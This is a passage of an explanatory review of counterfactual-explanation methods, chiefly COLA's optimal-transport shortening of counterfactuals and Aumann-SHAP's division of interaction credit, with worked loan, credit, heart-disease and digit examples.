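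If a row has several matches, COLA either copies from the strongest match or averages them all. The bank can refuse the average even if it accepts every match, as with the £13,000 loan earlier.

### What the theorems prove

You and colleagues justify optimal transport with a bound on how far the original predictions are from the target ones:

W₁(f(x), y*) ≤ L × √(Σ pᵢⱼ‖xᵢ − rⱼ‖²), summed over all pairs of rows.

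The left side is the smallest average gap between the original predictions and the targets y* across all ways of pairing them. On the right, pᵢⱼ is the weight that links original row i to counterfactual j, and L is the fastest rate at which the model's output can change. Optimal transport finds the matching that minimizes the right side.

The shortened counterfactual does not appear in this bound. For our applicant, the left side is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 and the right side is about 1.10, whichever change COLA keeps. A second theorem shows that the shortened counterfactual is no farther from the original than the row COLA copies from. This is true of any method that copies some of the values and leaves the others unchanged.

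Neither theorem guarantees that the model accepts the result. If the bank's threshold were 0.25, the bank would accept (0,0) but refuse both (0,1) and (1,0), so COLA limited to one change would always return a refused application. In Fernández-Loría and colleagues' first example, the scores were 6, 6 and 10, and only changing the first two features together could reverse the decision. COLA limited to two changes would pick that pair about 20% of the time. The abstract of You and colleagues' 2026 conference version describes the method as "preserving the target effect", which is a claim about its experiments.

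Checking each shortened row takes only one prediction, but COLA's published algorithm doesn't include this check. *DISCOVER* (Gu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a related method that alters a group's data to shift the whole distribution of its predictions. The method ends with such a check and returns nothing if the check fails.

The COLA paper also states a theorem that its payoffs are causal effects, but warns readers not to interpret its scores as causal. Both can be right if the theorem is about setting a program's inputs, as in Janzing and colleagues' argument, and the warning is about changing a person's circumstances.

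### How many changes it removed

You and colleagues tested COLA with five generators and twelve types of model. They judged the shortened counterfactuals by how far these closed the gap between the original and target predictions across the whole group. The table shows the average number of changes per person. Its third column is the number of remaining changes divided by their share of the original changes.

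| Dataset | Features | Original changes (approx.) | Changes that close 80% of the gap | Changes that close all of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 9 | 7 | 1.7 | 3.1 |
| Hotel bookings | 29 | 17 | 2.5 | 4.4 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 15 | 8 | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| HELOC | 23 | 17 | 2.4 | 7.7 |

COLA kept 26% to 45% of the changes when it had to close the whole gap. The choice of reference points made a large difference. On German Credit, closing 80% of the gap took 5.3 changes with scores based on the training data and 1.7 with COLA, even though both copied values from the same matched rows. Optimal transport made less difference on HELOC, where matching people with counterfactuals at random took 2.7 changes and COLA took 2.4.

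No rival in the table closed the whole gap on any dataset. This is less impressive because the rival that used the same matched rows would have matched COLA's result by copying every value. Its failure probably reflects how many changes the researchers allowed.

On German Credit, COLA was also compared with the best possible choice of changes for a known matching, which can be computed only for small problems. COLA came close to this optimum for counterfactuals from DiCE but not for those from a nearest-neighbour search. The comparison used the group's average prediction, so it doesn't show how many individuals got the result they wanted.

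In *xai-cola*, Zhu and You (2026) released the method as a software library and tested it again. The table shows the percentage of feature changes the method removed. Two of the generators need a model's gradients, so they did not run those two on the logistic regression.

| Generator | German Credit, logistic regression | German Credit, neural network | COMPAS, logistic regression | COMPAS, neural network |
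|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter and colleagues' method | – | 10.4% | – | 13.8% |
| DiCE | 24.9% | 12.0% | 11.2% | 8.2% |
| GLOBE-CE | 9.2% | 8.4% | 14.4% | 10.0% |
| DisCount | – | 30.3% | – | 45.3% |

Zhu and You report a reduction of "up to 50%", but the largest figure in their table is 45.3%, and nine of the twelve are below 15%. The two highest figures for neural networks are both for DisCount, which moves a whole group's distribution at once and may leave more needless changes to remove. The table doesn't show how many of the shortened counterfactuals still produced the desired prediction.

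These reductions are also much smaller than the 55% to 74% in the first paper. One possible reason is that the library scores whole features, whereas the first paper could split a category such as housing into several columns, each with its own score. The models and the mix of generators also differed, so the reason for the gap is uncertain.

Neither paper compares COLA with the simplest alternative, which is to undo each change in turn and leave it undone if the model still gives the desired prediction. This takes 17 predictions for a counterfactual with 17 changes, and the result is always valid because every step includes a check. Albini and colleagues' trimming in 2023 was a more thorough version of this. Shapley scores have no clear advantage for a single person, though they may help when a group has to share a limited number of changes.

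A generator can also avoid needless changes from the start. *S-CFE*, by Sadiku, Wagner and colleagues, builds sparsity and a measure of plausibility into the search. COLA's experiments did not measure plausibility.

### Dividing the credit for a completed change

Even when a counterfactual contains no needless changes, someone may want to know how much each change contributed. CounterShapley calculates this with Shapley's rule. In *Aumann-SHAP*, Belahcen and Mussard (2026) object to how that rule treats interactions.

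They start by splitting the total change in the prediction into terms, one for each feature that changes and one for each combination of them. Let V(T) be the change in the prediction when only the features in T move to their counterfactual values. The term for a set of features U is

I(U) = Σ (−1)^(|U| − |T|) V(T), summed over all subsets T of U.

When our applicant moves from (1,1) to (0,0), clearing the debt alone lowers the risk by 0.6, clearing the missed payments alone lowers it by 0.5, and doing both lowers it by 0.8. The interaction term is −0.8 + 0.6 + 0.5 = 0.3, because the two changes together lower the risk by 0.3 less than the sum of their separate effects. Shapley's rule divides every such term equally among its features, as *Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs* (2021) also proves. Subtracting 0.15 from each separate effect gives the usual credits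 of 0.45 for the debt and 0.35 for the missed payments.

Equal division uses only the model's outputs at the corners, where each feature has either its original or its counterfactual value. To use the points in between as well, Belahcen and Mussard divide each feature's move into m small steps and treat the steps as the players. The payoff of a set of steps is the size of the interaction term when each feature has moved only by its own steps in that set. Each step then gets a Shapley value, and a feature's share of the term is the sum of its steps' values.

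Take a model that returns x₁²x₂ and a move from (0,0) to (1,1). Neither feature has any effect alone, so the whole change of 1 is an interaction, and equal division gives each feature 1/2. Now divide the moves into steps. A step by x₂ adds 1/m times the square of the distance x₁ has already covered. Averaged over all orders of the steps, x₂ receives

1/3 + 1/(6m),

and x₁ receives the rest. With one step each, the shares are 1/2 and 1/2. With two steps, x₁ gets 7/12 and x₂ gets 5/12. As m grows, the shares approach 2/3 and 1/3.

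As the number of steps nears the limit, with the steps in random order, the features move almost in proportion, along the straight line between the two points. A feature's share is then its slope added up along that line. At a distance t along it, the slope is 2t² for x₁ and t² for x₂, so x₁ gets twice as much as x₂. Belahcen and Mussard tested the same function with the two features swapped and a separate third one added. They report shares of 0.667 and 0.333 at 50 steps, but these are the limits, and the exact values are 0.663 and 0.337.

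For a smooth model, as the steps get smaller, each feature's total across the terms approaches the value that integrated gradients gives it between the original and the counterfactual. Aumann-SHAP adds the breakdown into terms and a version that works for models without gradients, such as tree ensembles. For a term with k features, each changed in m steps, the calculation takes about k(m + 1)ᵏ operations. With three features and ten steps each, that is about 4,000, compared with about a billion for going through every set of small steps. The number still grows quickly with k, so for larger counterfactuals the researchers drop small terms or sample.

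The limit assumes that all features change together and in proportion, so Belahcen and Mussard overstate the case when they call it the "ground truth" and equal division biased. If someone changed x₁ completely before changing x₂, the whole effect would occur when x₂ changed.

The limit also depends on how the form records a feature. For example, x₁²x₂ is the volume of a box with a square base of side x₁ and height x₂. If the form recorded the area of the base instead of its side, the model would multiply area by height, and the limit would give each 1/2, even though the box and its growth are the same. Equal division gives each feature 1/2 whether the form records the side or the area.

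### Heart disease and handwritten digits

In a test on heart disease data, Belahcen and Mussard explained the difference between a patient without the disease and one with it. The patient with the disease had higher cholesterol (258 instead of 240), a lower maximum heart rate (157 instead of 171) and a larger abnormality on an exercise test (2.6 instead of 0.9). The interaction term for all three features was 0.0103. Equal division gave each feature about 0.0034, but Aumann-SHAP gave cholesterol −0.0044, heart rate 0.0069 and the exercise result 0.0077.

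They warn that the positive share for cholesterol could direct treatment at the wrong target, but the numbers don't support so serious a warning. The term is tiny, and cholesterol also appears in three other terms: its own and those for its pairs with each of the other two features. So the sign of one share doesn't show whether higher cholesterol raised the prediction overall.

Success is easier to judge in their test with images. They took an image of a 1 and an image of a 7, ranked the 109 pixels that differed, and changed them in order of rank until a neural network recognised a 7.

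| Ranking | Pixels changed for a 50% probability of 7 | Pixels changed for a 90% probability |
|---|---|---|
| Aumann-SHAP | 4 | 6 |
| Equal division | 5 | 6 |
| Largest difference in brightness | 14 | 21 |

Both game-theoretic rankings did far better than ranking by brightness, but one beat the other by only a single pixel. Belahcen and Mussard estimated the scores from 200 random orders and tested only one pair of images, so that advantage could easily be chance.

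### Features with no values in between

On German Credit, Belahcen and Mussard explained how an applicant's creditworthiness score could rise from 0.144 to about 0.80 in a counterfactual that changed four features. The score was the lowest of three different models' probabilities.

| Feature | Equal division | Aumann-SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Checking account | 0.333 | 0.439 |
| Credit history | 0.177 | 0.093 |
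| Loans elsewhere | 0.130 | 0.113 |
| Housing | 0.017 | 0.012 |

The checking account ranked first under both methods, but credit history and loans elsewhere switched ranks. Most of the difference came from interactions with the checking account. Its interaction with credit history was worth about 0.132. Equal division gives each feature 0.066, whereas Aumann-SHAP gave 0.114 to the checking account and 0.018 to credit history. The paper's text describes credit history's contribution here as negative, although its share is positive. The two methods ranked the features differently for 17 (12.3%) of 138 refused applicants with successful counterfactuals.

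Belahcen and Mussard suggest that such differences affect which feature a client should change first. But the model can compute the effect of a first change directly, without any division of credit.

The four features raise a harder problem because they are categories. A person can't be 40% of the way from renting a home to owning one, so there is no path along which an interaction could build up. For such features, Belahcen and Mussard take a weighted average of the model's outputs for the two real values, which avoids giving the model an impossible input. At 40% of the way, the output for the old value has a weight of 0.6 and the output for the new value 0.4.

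If every feature in a term is a category, this rule always divides the term equally. When debt is a fraction s of the way to its new value and missed payments are a fraction t of the way, the interaction term in the loan example is 0.3 × s × t. This product is symmetric in s and t, so each feature gets half, however many steps the calculation uses. The terms in the German Credit example should therefore also have split equally. They didn't, probably because the program gave the models in-between values that no real application can have.

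The division then depends on how a model responds to impossible inputs. Suppose the loan model is a decision tree that tests whether debt is above 0.7 and missed payments are above 0.3. As both fall together from 1 to 0, debt passes its threshold first. The interaction appears only when missed payments pass theirs, so with many small steps Aumann-SHAP assigns the whole interaction to missed payments. It credits debt with a reduction of 0.6 and missed payments with 0.2. Swapping the thresholds would change the credits to 0.3 for debt and 0.5 for missed payments, although both trees give the same prediction for every application that anyone could submit.
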